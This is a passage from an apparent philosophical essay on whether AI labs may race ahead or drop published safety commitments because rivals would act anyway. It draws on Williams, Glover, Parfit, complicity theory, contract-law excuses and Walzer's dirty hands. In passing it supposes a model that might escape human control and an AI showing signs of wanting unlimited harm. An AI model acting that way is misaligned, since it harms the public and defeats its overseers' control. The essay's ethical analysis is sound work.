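Others set conditions. Dylan Moore of OpenAI did not want the United States to slow down while competitors continued to advance. His colleague Alex Zhao thought American labs could coordinate with each other and that a race with China was the much greater danger. Stephanie Chan of Google mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors and helps explain why the signatories turned to the government.

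The statement is weaker evidence of what the companies would do than the list of names suggests. Most people risked little by signing, although 267 of the first 1,134 signatories preferred to stay anonymous. About 4 per cent of the staff at the three companies in the table had signed, and they were presumably more worried than their colleagues. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome tools that bound everyone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a critic of the labs, complained that the wording was too soft, and that "may need" was a concession made to collect signatures.

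In a September letter, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called on the labs to work together and said that coordinating the pace of AI development was likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

In the short run, the statement may help a company that wants to go ahead. More than a thousand insiders have endorsed the view that competition puts intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone, and any lab can quote them. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. That work would take staff and money, and might require a company to show rivals things it would prefer to keep private, so rivals could learn more about the company's intentions from it than from another signature.

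## Whether it matters that someone else would have done it

Suppose a lab tries and fails to coordinate with its rivals, and can show that they will cause the same harm whether or not it goes ahead. Its marginal risk is then zero. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the lab may then go ahead. Two papers that shaped the modern debate use a similar example, a scientist who is offered work on weapons.

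### George and the keener chemist

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams describes George, a new chemistry PhD with poor health and small children, who can't find a job. An older colleague can get him one in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague argues that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who would probably push the research along faster.

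In Williams's other example, a botanist called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of the villagers. If Jim accepts, the captain will free the other nineteen. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and would find both answers obvious. Williams thinks the utilitarian is wrong about George and probably right about Jim, but he denies that the answer in Jim's case is obvious.

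Bernard Williams argues against what he calls negative responsibility, the doctrine that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. In his example, a captain offers to free nineteen of twenty captives if Jim shoots one, and if Jim refuses, Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim could prevent that by accepting, but he doesn't make Pedro shoot by refusing. Pedro and the captain have plans of their own, and Williams writes that if the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying. The same is true of a company that says a rival's release forced it to make its own.

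Williams uses "integrity" to mean that a person's actions come from the convictions around which he has built his life. A utilitarian has to be ready to drop any conviction whenever other people's plans change which action would have the best consequences. On that view, George would have to develop weapons he abhors because others want them developed.

This argument applies only partly to companies, since a company has no life to build around its convictions. A safety framework can still play a similar role by stating what the company stands for, and a company that abandons its framework whenever a rival makes a move lets its rivals set its policy. But an AI lab exists to build AI, so unlike George, it can't say that the work itself goes against its deepest convictions, only that doing the work without certain safeguards does.

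Williams leaves open exactly why George's case differs from Jim's. He suggests it may matter that the people Jim can save are standing in front of him, whereas George's possible victims are hypothetical, in the future, or somewhere else. The villagers are also begging Jim to accept. On both counts, most decisions to drop an AI safeguard look more like George's, because the people at risk are unknown and nobody has asked them.

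### The bandits and the beans

Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) also begins with a scientist who takes up weapons research because somebody else would do it otherwise. He notes that if this excuse works, it also works for a hired killer or the overseer of a gas chamber, because somebody will always take those jobs. He still finds the excuse hard to refute, particularly for people who, like him, judge acts by their consequences.

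He distinguishes the claim that an act makes very little difference from the claim that it makes none. People often confuse the two.

His best-known story is about acts that make very little difference. A hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each eats one villager's meal. The next week they have moral doubts. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so the bandits leave thinking that none of them has harmed anyone, but the villagers are as hungry as they were after the first raid.

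Glover's principle of divisibility says that when harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for the fraction they cause, even if it is too small to notice. If a hundred equal acts together do noticeable harm, each does a hundredth of it. The principle applies well to the harm a company does by speeding up the race. If ten releases together shorten the time defenders have to prepare by ten months, and each contributes equally, then each takes away a month, which no company can dismiss as negligible.

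But the bean example doesn't refute the replacement argument. If one bandit had stayed at home, every villager would have had one more bean. A lab that says "others will" is claiming, in effect, that another bandit would have eaten that bean. Glover compares this case to voting in an election that is already decided, where one more vote has no effect at all. If a lab's substitution rate really is 1, the principle of divisibility assigns it no share of the direct harm.

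Glover rejects the reply "what if everyone did that?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that an honest description of the scientist's act has to include the fact that someone equally qualified would take the job. When that fact is included, asking what would happen if everyone acted that way gives the same answer as asking what this one act will do. Versions of the question that leave out how others will behave can lead to disaster. A country might disarm because it would be good if every country did, and be destroyed because it was the only one that did. Labs make much the same argument against pausing alone.

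Glover puts more trust in side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can do something useful instead. His refusal may make such research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He also avoids the strain that doing work he despises would put on his character. If he takes the job, the disappointed applicants will do none of this and will only complain about the lack of jobs.

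Glover admits that these side effects may be too small to matter for an obscure scientist with a large family to feed. It would be different for somebody like Bertrand Russell, whose refusal people would notice. Williams likewise sets aside the precedent George might create, because George isn't a public figure. A frontier lab is in the public eye, so the side effects that both philosophers play down for a private person could be among the largest effects of its decision.

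### Harm that several labs cause together

Kagan (2011) describes the general puzzle for people who judge acts by their consequences. If enough people act a certain way, the result is bad, yet no single act seems to change it.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes two men who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong, even if it harms nobody by itself, because it is "one of a set of acts that together harm other people".

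The two companies in the earlier example are in the same position as the gunmen, since either alone would cause the same 100 units of harm. On Parfit's view both act wrongly, and neither can excuse itself by proving that its substitution rate is 1.

Parfit limits the group to the smallest set of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting otherwise. That rules out bystanders, and it can also rule out somebody who acts second. In one of his cases, X poisons a man, who will die in agony within minutes. Y then saves another person's life in the only way possible, which also kills the poisoned man at once and painlessly. If X had not used the poison, Y would not have killed the man, so X is the only member of the group and Y acts rightly. If Y had meant to kill the man all along, both would belong to the group.

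A lab that follows a reckless rival could be in either position, depending on whether it would have held back if the rival had. The fact that the rival went first doesn't show which. The lab's behaviour when it was ahead is better evidence. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public before any rival had released a comparable model, which suggests that it would sometimes hold back without being forced to. Parfit's rescuer also saves somebody's life, whereas a lab that follows its rival to keep its customers would still have to name some benefit to other people.

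This test is lenient toward companies that follow others. In the earlier example of five companies that drop a safeguard one after another, suppose the first company's decision is enough to cause all the harm. The first company is then the only member of the group, and the other four have done nothing wrong by this test, even though each was willing to drop the safeguard once enough others had.

Parfit later wrote, in an unfinished draft called *What We Together Do* (1988), that the mistake had been his own and that we never need to appeal to what groups do together. He now put most weight on what each person had reason to believe. If each gunman meant to kill and knew nothing of the other, each is as guilty as any attempted murderer. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each acted wrongly by agreeing, because that made the other's shot more likely. If they had no agreement and each was certain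 that the other would fire, a consequentialist has a much harder time saying what either did wrong, and Parfit turns to their motives.

Few labs are in that last position, because they are rarely certain what a rival will do. Suppose a lab and one rival could each cause the same 100 units of harm, and the rival will hold back with probability q, whatever the lab does. If the lab holds back, it prevents all 100 units when the rival also holds back and none when the rival doesn't. On average it prevents 100q units, which is 5 units if q is 0.05. If holding back does no damage of its own, the lab should do it even if there is only a tiny chance that the rival will too, as Parfit says of such cases. If holding back would instead lose the lab influence worth 3 units to the public, it should still hold back to prevent the expected 5 units of harm, but it shouldn't if that influence is worth 8 units.

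The earlier formula applies here, with an expected substitution rate of 1 − q. A company that sets the rate at 1 because its rivals will *probably* go ahead is treating a probability as a certainty. When the possible harm is very large, the expected harm it leaves out can be large too.

Parfit's remark about agreements also applies to companies that have no agreement with each other. If two labs publish competitor clauses that refer to each other's conduct, each may make the other more likely to depart from its commitments, and both know this when they publish.

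The draft weakens the case against the labs less than it might seem to, because on both of Parfit's accounts, labs act wrongly if they encourage one another to go ahead or ignore a real chance of stopping together. The two accounts differ only on a lab with good evidence that nobody else will stop.

### Complicity with and without a difference

Critics often call AI labs complicit, meaning that the labs contribute to a wrong that is partly or mainly someone else's. Philosophers disagree about how much difference someone has to make to a wrong to be complicit in it.

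Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that a person who intentionally takes part in a collective wrong is accountable for what the group does, even if his own part made no difference. His main example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, where the city would have burned much the same without any one airman. This view fits a lab's employees better than it fits the lab. An engineer who helps train a dangerous model has joined the company's project, and can't excuse himself by saying that someone else would have taken his job. Competing labs are trying to defeat each other, so it is a stretch to say that they share a project. Katz, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, finds a similar difficulty with consumers, whose purchases are hard to see as joining in anything.

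John Gardner takes nearly the opposite view. His *Complicity and causality* starts from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark, which Glover also discusses, that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Solzhenitsyn implies that a person can be tainted by their part in a wrong even if they make no difference to it. Gardner argues that nobody can be complicit in that way, and that accomplices do make a difference, through what the main wrongdoer does.

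On Gardner's view, a lab is not an accomplice to its users' crimes if its release changed nothing about them. Very few labs could rely on this. If a criminal attacks a hospital in March with one company's model instead of in June with another's, the first company has made a difference by changing when the attack happened.

Katz's own position lies between the two. Someone can contribute causally to a harm that would have happened anyway, as each of Parfit's gunmen did by firing a bullet that was enough to kill. A model that criminals use in an attack has contributed to the attack, even if they had another model ready. But Katz accepts that this leaves open the deeper question of why anyone should avoid such a tiny contribution.

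### Scoring one release

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat complicity as a matter of degree. Their examples include aid workers who deal with militias in order to reach the wounded. An accomplice, for them, need not share the wrongdoer's aims or join in his plan, and it is enough to contribute knowingly. Joseph Reagle's summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their measure of blame as a formula:

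blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is a good test case. The wrong in question is a crime that someone else commits, such as an extortion attack that shuts down a hospital's computers for a week. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are rough illustrations, since Lepora and Goodin provide no scale for AI models.

1. Badness of the main wrong. The attack endangers patients, but it is far from the worst thing people fear from AI. Score: 0.5.
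2. Responsibility. This depends on whether the company acted voluntarily, knew that it might be contributing, and knew that what it contributed to was wrong. Z.ai chose to publish the weights and acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with them. It did not know of any particular attack. Score: 0.8.
3. Contribution. Lepora and Goodin consider, among other things, how central the contribution was, how close it was to the wrong, and whether the contributor could reverse it. No other downloadable model could hack as well in October, and nobody can recall published weights. But the attackers still had to choose a target and carry out the attack. Score: 0.5.
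4. Shared purpose. Nothing suggests that Z.ai wanted anyone to attack hospitals, and it gave security partners two weeks with the model first. Score: 0.

The result is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. The table compares this with two imaginary variations.

| Release | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 as released | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 |
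| An equally capable, equally unprotected model is already public | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| The same, but the company wants the attacks to succeed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |

The replacement argument affects only the number for contribution. In the second row, it removes four fifths of the blame. The rest remains because Lepora and Goodin also count contributions that are only potentially causal, and the attackers might have chosen this model. In the third row, it hardly matters that others would have helped, because a company that shares the attackers' purpose is to blame for sharing it, regardless of what it contributes.

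The formula covers only wrongs that other people commit. If a lab trains a model that might escape human control, and does so without adequate safeguards, the lab is the main wrongdoer and can't claim the reduced blame of an accomplice. Acting together with other labs doesn't reduce its blame either. Lepora and Goodin hold that when several people commit a wrong together, each is fully responsible for it. The replacement argument can therefore remove the most blame when users misuse a model that they could easily have replaced, and the least when the danger comes from the lab's own training.

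### What clean hands cost other people

To a consequentialist, much of this is irrelevant. Suppose the keener chemist would develop a weapon that kills 1,000 people, and George, working slowly and without enthusiasm, would develop one that kills 600. If George refuses the job, 400 more people die, and they gain nothing from his integrity. Williams concedes as much about Jim, writing that the villagers "quite properly, have no interest" in Jim's integrity.

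Glover says that people who refuse in such cases avoid doing the harmful act themselves, but others will probably suffer for it. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. An angel is pulling her out with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks. Glover would tell Jim this story if Jim said that he had read Bernard Williams and had to preserve his integrity rather than save nineteen lives. If Jim said instead that he simply couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would see an admirable trait that was too strong in him.

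Glover also denies that ignoring a moral feeling means losing one's integrity. Someone revolted by experiments on animals may think about what medicine gains from them and decide, without betraying himself, that his first reaction was exaggerated. Glover suspects that we confuse judging people with judging acts when we rightly admire those who refuse to take part in a wrong and then assume that refusing was right.

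The point applies equally to AI. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start in finding holes in critical software. If Anthropic had refused on principle to build such models, some of those holes would probably still have been open when GLM-5.3 appeared. A patient whose hospital stayed open because those holes were fixed has good reason to be glad that the company didn't put its own innocence first, and it would be hard to explain to her why it should have.

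But the replacement argument is stronger in George's case than in the AI race. The weapons laboratory has one vacancy, so if George takes it, the keener man can't, and the research slows down. A new AI lab doesn't take a rival's place in this way. It is as if George opened a second weapons laboratory and promised to run it more carefully, while the first laboratory still hired the keener man.

People defending Anthropic online have compared it to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. The operation adds a risk but lowers the total. Critics reply that a surgeon needs the patient's consent. A defender could answer that nobody can ask eight billion people, and that doing nothing also exposes them to a risk they never agreed to. Both points are true, but they support letting governments decide more than they support letting one company decide for everyone.

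### Taking a job at a lab

An individual, though, can take a post that somebody less careful might otherwise fill. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years writing about the risk that AI could destroy humanity, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He explained why in unusual detail in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

He thinks the technology that Anthropic and its competitors are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He doesn't think cures and economic growth justify it either. He sees only one viable justification for trying to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which is that someone else may build it instead. He adds that there are bad versions of this justification, such as "I want to be part of the action".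 The clear solution in principle is to make sure that nobody builds superintelligence until we know how to do so safely, and he says he supports this.

Carlsmith joined because he believes, though not confidently, that Anthropic does more good than harm. He thinks it is unusually likely to do useful things that only a frontier company can do, such as research on frontier models and setting good standards for the industry. Even if the company did more harm than good, he thinks some people could rightly work there. He reasons that an employee by default strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, but that an individual's work, such as safety research, can push in a different direction. This is a stronger position than George's, since George could only hope to do harmful work badly.

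Carlsmith also considers an objection close to Parfit's. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, perhaps Anthropic should do what it would want every company to do, and stop. He replies that this reasoning applies only to companies that decide in a similar way, and that some have made clear they will keep racing regardless. His reply is reasonable as long as those companies' intentions are fixed. But several leaders and many employees of rival labs have since said they would like to slow down, so the objection again has some force for those labs.

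One reader commented that the post reads like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and suggested that Carlsmith could do more good by working for an international treaty. Glover's point about side effects supports this reader, since someone outside the labs can oppose the labs without seeming hypocritical. Carlsmith answers that people inside a company can also promote restraint, for instance by giving the world credible evidence of danger. He admits he is wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at crippling commercial cost.

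Other readers asked why Carlsmith would accept shares in a company whose model he might one day have to call unsafe. In his reply on LessWrong, he agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but said he would take the shares for now and keep the question open. His reasons included the good he could do by donating the money, his own security and his family. George's colleague also appealed to family. This doesn't show that Carlsmith chose wrongly, but someone who concludes that others would do the work anyway, and who earns a good deal by doing it, should want an outsider to check the reasoning.

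Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would do so. A commenter asked what would bring that time about, and quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, who was speaking only for himself. Karnofsky said that in uncertain cases the main question is what a pause would accomplish, and whether the world would take it seriously or laugh and carry on. Glover would reason the same way. But Karnofsky also imagined an AI that could do unlimited harm and was showing concrete signs of wanting to. In that case he would say, "I don't want to be a part of this," and he did not ask what rivals would do.

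## When a public promise may be given up, and what is owed afterwards

Suppose two labs release equally dangerous models on the same day, with equally weak safeguards, and one of them had promised not to. Considerations of substitution rates and complicity apply equally to both, so if the lab that promised has done something worse, it must be because it broke its promise.

### What a promise adds

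T. M. Scanlon's influential account of promising starts from the person who receives the promise. His Principle F, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes, applies when A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something, knows that B wants to be sure of it, means to reassure B, and both understand all this. A must then do it unless B releases A or A has some "special justification". Even if B loses no money or time, A wrongs B by inviting B to count on something and then not doing it.

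A safety framework fits this description fairly well, since a company publishes one largely to reassure people. But on Scanlon's account the company makes a promise only to people who know about it, which leaves out most of those its models could harm. It still has other duties to them, such as not endangering them. It is also hard to see who could release the company from its promise. A friend can release you from a promise you made to them, but nobody can do that on behalf of the public, except perhaps a legislature.

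Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that a promise invites people to rely on it, and that breaking it wrongs only those who lose something by doing so. To find out whether a lab wronged anyone by breaking a pledge, one would then look for people such as an engineer who turned down another job because of the pledge, or a legislator who left a rule out of a bill because the companies had already promised to follow it.

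Other philosophers base the duty to keep a promise on the practice of promising. John Rawls argued that anyone who benefits from a just practice has to follow its rules, so someone who breaks a promise free-rides on the trust that other people's honesty has built. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, contrasts this with the view that a broken promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. Scanlon's view seems right for promises between friends. If you forget to collect me from the station, you have let me down, and hardly anyone else. The practice matters more for safety frameworks, because they are voluntary and useful only while people believe them. A lab that drops its promise makes its rivals' promises less believable too.

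The practice view also handles a case Scanlon calls the profligate pal better. The pal is a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. If promises bind only through the expectations they create, he seems free to break that one too. A lab that had rewritten its policy often enough could likewise argue that nobody should have expected the latest version to last, but it would be very odd if being unreliable freed a company from its commitments.

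### What contract law excuses

All these theories allow some exceptions. If I promise to drive you to the airport and on the way find an injured cyclist, I should take the cyclist to a hospital instead. It is hard to say which other changes of circumstance justify breaking a promise.

Thomas Hobbes's account of promises offers both the best defence of labs that give up their commitments and the best objection to that defence. He wrote that somebody who kept every promise where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others". But he also held that a fear can cancel an agreement only if it comes from something that happened after the agreement was made, because whatever did not stop a man from promising "ought not to be admitted as a hindrance of performing".

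Courts have long had to decide which surprises are bad enough to excuse someone from keeping a promise. Their cases are useful here, although a safety framework is not normally a contract. Wirtz (2012), in *Revolting Developments*, describes a builder in St Paul, Minnesota, who agreed in 1868 to put up a building on a particular plot. It collapsed at three storeys, and his second attempt also collapsed, because the plot was quicksand. The court held that he should have drained it, since only impossibility would excuse him.

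American courts are less strict today. They release a party from a contract if an event has made performance "impracticable", provided that the party did not cause the event or accept the risk of it, and that both sides had assumed it wouldn't happen. Competitive pressure fits nearly all of these conditions poorly.

Higher cost alone seldom justifies giving up a promise. According to the official comment printed with the D.C. Code, a higher cost or a rise or collapse in the market does not normally excuse a party from performing a contract, because businesses make fixed-price contracts precisely to cover such risks. In *Transatlantic Financing Corporation v. United States of America*, reproduced by Trans-Lex, a ship carrying wheat to Iran had to sail round Africa after the Suez Canal closed in 1956. The detour added about $44,000 to a contract worth about $306,000. The court refused to make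 the government pay extra, and defined something as "impracticable" when it can be done only at an "excessive and unreasonable cost".

Foresight counts against the party too. Under the official comment, there is no excuse if the problem was "sufficiently foreshadowed" when the parties made their contract. Courts differ on how far to take this. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), the California Supreme Court reasoned that anyone who could foresee a risk and didn't provide for it had probably accepted it. The *Restatement*, an influential summary of American contract law, treats foresight as only one piece of evidence. Wirtz prefers the *Restatement*'s approach because people can reasonably disregard a risk they are able to imagine. But a lab could hardly claim that it reasonably disregarded the risk of competition, since OpenAI's Charter was already warning of a race in 2018.

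Courts also don't excuse people from a promise when they caused the difficulty themselves. Two railways agreed to share a Chicago passenger terminal for ten years, with one as the tenant. When Amtrak was created, both handed it their passenger trains, and the tenant stopped paying rent because it no longer needed the station. The court made the tenant pay because giving up the trains had been its own business decision. AI labs don't create all the competitive pressure they later cite for departing from their commitments, but each strong model they release adds to it.

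In an even closer case, from 1966, a company called Wegematic won a government order by advertising a "truly revolutionary" computer that it was still developing, then said engineering problems had made delivery impracticable. Judge Henry Friendly refused to excuse the company. If he did, he wrote, manufacturers in new fields could win customers with what were "only aspirations" and bear no risk if these failed.

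Some events would pass the test, such as a government order to hand over a model that a lab had promised to keep locked up. Under the official comment, obeying a regulation counts as an excuse unless the party claiming the excuse helped bring the regulation about.

Other rules are more lenient. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that drafts model rules for commercial contracts, gives the example of a buyer in the former East Germany whose market for some imported goods vanished after reunification. The buyer may plead hardship, which entitles it to ask for new terms, and a court may change or end the contract if the talks fail. In American law, according to ALI and NCCUSL's *Official Comments to Article 2*, a market shift that turns a deal into a loss can be a good reason to seek a modification, even where it would not excuse a breach. A lab under pressure may therefore have good grounds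 for asking to be released from a commitment, but that does not entitle it to release itself.

### A promise made for a race

A pledge to hold a model back until its safeguards are ready has little effect if the lab loses nothing by waiting. It matters when waiting means falling behind a competitor. The pledge was made for that situation, so competition does not excuse dropping it.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led work on Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the policy, admits that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He told them to ignore him if he begged to be let go, so even persuasive begging was no reason to untie him.

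A lab can't justify giving up a promise by citing competitive pressure that the promise was meant to withstand, but other kinds of competitive pressure may justify it. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether someone explaining the promise on the day it was made would have named this pressure as an example of what it had to withstand. Anyone would have named lost customers and a shrinking lead, but probably not a hostile state about to use a powerful system in an attack that only the lab's next model could stop.

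Anthropic's 2023 exception for an "extreme emergency" made roughly this distinction, so the company could not easily claim that ordinary competition had always been an unwritten exception. Wirtz describes a court that reasoned similarly. Union Carbide had agreed to sell ethanol at a price that could rise with its costs, up to a limit. When the oil cartel pushed its costs far above the limit, the judge held that the limit showed that Union Carbide was meant to bear the loss.

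A lab's best argument is that it foresaw rivals but assumed something else, such as that governments would soon impose the same rule on everyone. Under the American test, this argument helps only if the people relying on the promise made the same assumption. Wirtz thinks that requirement is a mistake. He would ask whether the assumption was reasonable, and would also give more protection to the other side's interests. Under his approach, a lab might get some relief if it could show it had good reason to expect regulation, but it would still have to consider the people who had trusted it.

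### Was it ever a firm promise?

Karnofsky's main defence is that the promise was conditional. He writes that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that the text always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones. A visible condition limits a promise. If I say I'll come to dinner unless my daughter is ill, I haven't let you down by staying at home with her. But Scanlon's account looks at what the company knowingly led people to expect, so a condition in the small print is little help if the headline and the staff gave a firmer impression. How far people relied on Anthropic's pledge is an empirical question.

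A related defence is that a safety framework is a policy, and companies change policies all the time. A shop that decides to close on Sundays from next month hasn't broken a promise. Contract lawyers call a promise illusory if the person making it can drop it at will, and a framework that a lab can revise without limit comes close to being one.

A lab that relies on this defence has to give up the credit it received for making a commitment. It can't tell recruits and legislators that it has bound itself and later say it was only describing its current plans. Friendly's objection to Wegematic applies here almost word for word. Anthropic's announcements also distinguished the policy's details from its core commitment. In October 2024, *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* presented a "more flexible" version while "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models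 without adequate safeguards. A reader would reasonably have concluded that the company might change its tests but would keep that commitment.

A right to revise would be easier to accept if it had limits. For example, a lab could promise to give 90 days' notice before weakening a commitment, and to exempt models already in training from the change. It could still change its mind, but it couldn't weaken a commitment as soon as keeping it became difficult.

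The third defence, that keeping the promise would defeat its purpose, is much stronger. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's main justification for its 2026 rewrite was a version of this defence, the worry that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful developers. Suppose I promise to water your garden while you are away, and the city then announces that the tap water will kill plants. I shouldn't water it, and you would be annoyed if I did.

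In that example we both know what the promise was for, but people can disagree about the purpose of a lab's pledge. If it was to lower the total risk from AI, holding back could in principle defeat that purpose. If it was to assure people that this company would not endanger them, the company achieves that by holding back, whatever its rivals do. The pledge was also meant to give other labs and governments something to build on, and a departure damages that directly.

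I would also need good evidence about the water before I let your garden die. A lab needs good evidence about the substitution rate and the other quantities in the earlier formula. It has to estimate them from the standpoint of the people it made the promise to, since it can't ask them.

Williams and Freund mention another of Anthropic's reasons. Crossing a capability threshold triggered such burdensome measures that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. This defect would exist even if no rival misbehaved. But it doesn't show that Anthropic had to give up the promise, because letting an outsider decide when a model has crossed the threshold would remove much of the temptation.

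### When everyone is doing it

Business ethicists have studied a neighbouring excuse. Green (1991), in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?*, proposes five conditions for deciding when a widespread bad practice justifies joining in. Loosely put, they ask whether:

1. refusing would do the firm serious harm that it has no reasonable way to avoid;
2. the harm that joining in does to others is in proportion to this;
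3. joining in would avoid encouraging others to behave badly;
4. refusing would fail to discourage them;
5. refusing would unavoidably expose other people to serious harm.

Green uses "unavoidable" in a strict sense. Financial hardship doesn't make breaking a promise unavoidable if the firm can bear it, but it may if every alternative would put the firm out of business. Most decisions to drop a single safeguard don't meet this standard, since the usual alternative is a delay.

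The conditions about encouragement are even harder for a frontier lab to meet. Green wants a firm to treat its conduct as a public rule and ask what would follow if everyone knew about it. He discusses Bernard Williams's story of Jim, who can save nineteen villagers by shooting one, and argues that if people were known to accept such offers, more people would make them. Competitor clauses have a similar weakness, because a careless developer that reads them learns that it can get its rivals to lower their safeguards by going first.

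Green's fifth condition covers the claim that people would suffer more if the lab stood aside. He calls it the *Judenrat* condition, after the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe, whose members often argued that they had to cooperate with terrible orders to prevent something worse. Green considers the argument logically valid but says it usually proved tragically wrong on the facts. The comparison is extreme and shouldn't be pushed far for AI companies, but it shows that people can sincerely believe they are preventing something worse when they aren't.

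*Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991), a reply to Green, points out that children try the excuse "everybody's doing it" on their parents without success. Green's conditions are strict enough that the excuse would fail for most firms too.

### What competitors may do to each other

In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, the philosopher Joseph Heath defends a more permissive view of competition. He argues that colleagues in an organisation owe one another cooperation, but that competitors in a market are adversaries and should not be held to the same code. A firm may cut its prices knowing that a rival will go bankrupt, much as a boxer may hit someone in the ring whom he may not hit in the street.

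The permission has limits. A review on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2015) explains that Heath's rules are meant to steer competition towards gains for everyone involved. Firms therefore act wrongly when they profit from market failures, for example by polluting a river and leaving others to pay for the damage. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, Heath thinks companies would have no further social responsibility for the environment if they bore all such costs and charged customers the full price.

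Heath's theory allows a lab to poach a rival's staff and take its customers. But the public bears the danger that a model poses to it, and the lab and its customers do not, so cutting safeguards to win the race is more like polluting than like cutting prices. The theory is among the friendliest to competition in business ethics, yet it does not support this kind of departure.

His critics reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Baily (2024), in *Reconciling Traditional Morality and the Morality of Competition*, argues that competitors need no separate morality because ordinary morality can account for what they do. Sinnicks (2022), in *On the Analogy Between Business and Sport*, objects that harms people risk voluntarily differ from those they don't. Unlike a boxer, patients in a hospital that criminals attack with an AI model have not agreed to the risk.

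### Dirty hands

Some departures may pass all these tests. Whether the company has still wronged anybody is an example of what the political theorist Michael Walzer called the problem of dirty hands.

In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) describes a decent candidate who can win an important election only by promising a corrupt local boss control of school building contracts. In his other example, a new leader has always condemned torture but orders it for a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs will go off within a day. Walzer thinks that both may be doing the right thing, that both are guilty, and that feeling sad about it isn't enough.

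The candidate is the better comparison for a lab. Walzer notes that some of his supporters back him because they believe he won't make such deals. If he makes one, he lets them down, even if the deal is for the best.

Walzer distinguishes an excuse, which typically admits a fault, from a justification, which denies one. Hamlet offers both when he tells his mother "I must be cruel only to be kind". A lab that says only that its new policy is safer overall is justifying the change. If it adds that it has disappointed people who trusted the old policy, it also admits a fault.

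Walzer describes three ways of thinking about such a person. Niccolò Machiavelli taught rulers "how not to be good" and held that success would excuse them, but never described what they should feel or what penalty they should face. Max Weber's politician is a tragic hero who knowingly gives up his soul and suffers for it. Walzer distrusts this figure because "he himself fixes the price he pays" and because he may be a hypocrite. Albert Camus wrote about assassins in tsarist Russia who kill for a just cause and then accept execution. Walzer finds Camus's view the most attractive, but adopts a milder version closer to civil disobedience, in which people break a rule openly and accept the penalty. He concedes that hardly anyone is in a position to punish politicians.

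Companies can imitate all three models. One may point to its good results, and another may have a chief executive who writes movingly about the difficulty of the decision. But a company has no conscience, and an executive's distress compensates nobody. Camus's model suits companies best because it requires a loss that somebody else can check, whether or not the company has feelings.

Many philosophers think the idea of dirty hands is confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* describes Kai Nielsen's objection that a person facing two evils should choose the lesser and does no wrong by choosing it. In his view, she may feel guilty without being guilty. Neil Levy and Tamar Meisels criticise the further idea of punishing or shaming people for doing what they had to do.

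Walzer answers a related suggestion, that guilt is merely a useful feeling that keeps people from breaking rules too easily. He argues that anyone who believed this would soon stop feeling guilty. That seems true, but it doesn't show that Nielsen is wrong about the guilt itself.

We can settle much about broken promises without deciding whether Walzer or Nielsen is right. If you missed your flight because I took the cyclist to hospital, I'm not guilty of anything, but I still owe you an explanation and probably some help with a new ticket. Walzer cites Robert Nozick's suggestion that someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may still have a "duty to make reparations", which Nielsen could also accept.

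### Whether a company can claim a politician's licence

Walzer gives three reasons why we single out politicians from "other entrepreneurs": they claim to act in our name, they rule over us, and they use violence. He allows that people can get dirty hands in private life too, so a company could also be in this situation. But he thinks these three features are why the problem arises most dramatically in politics.

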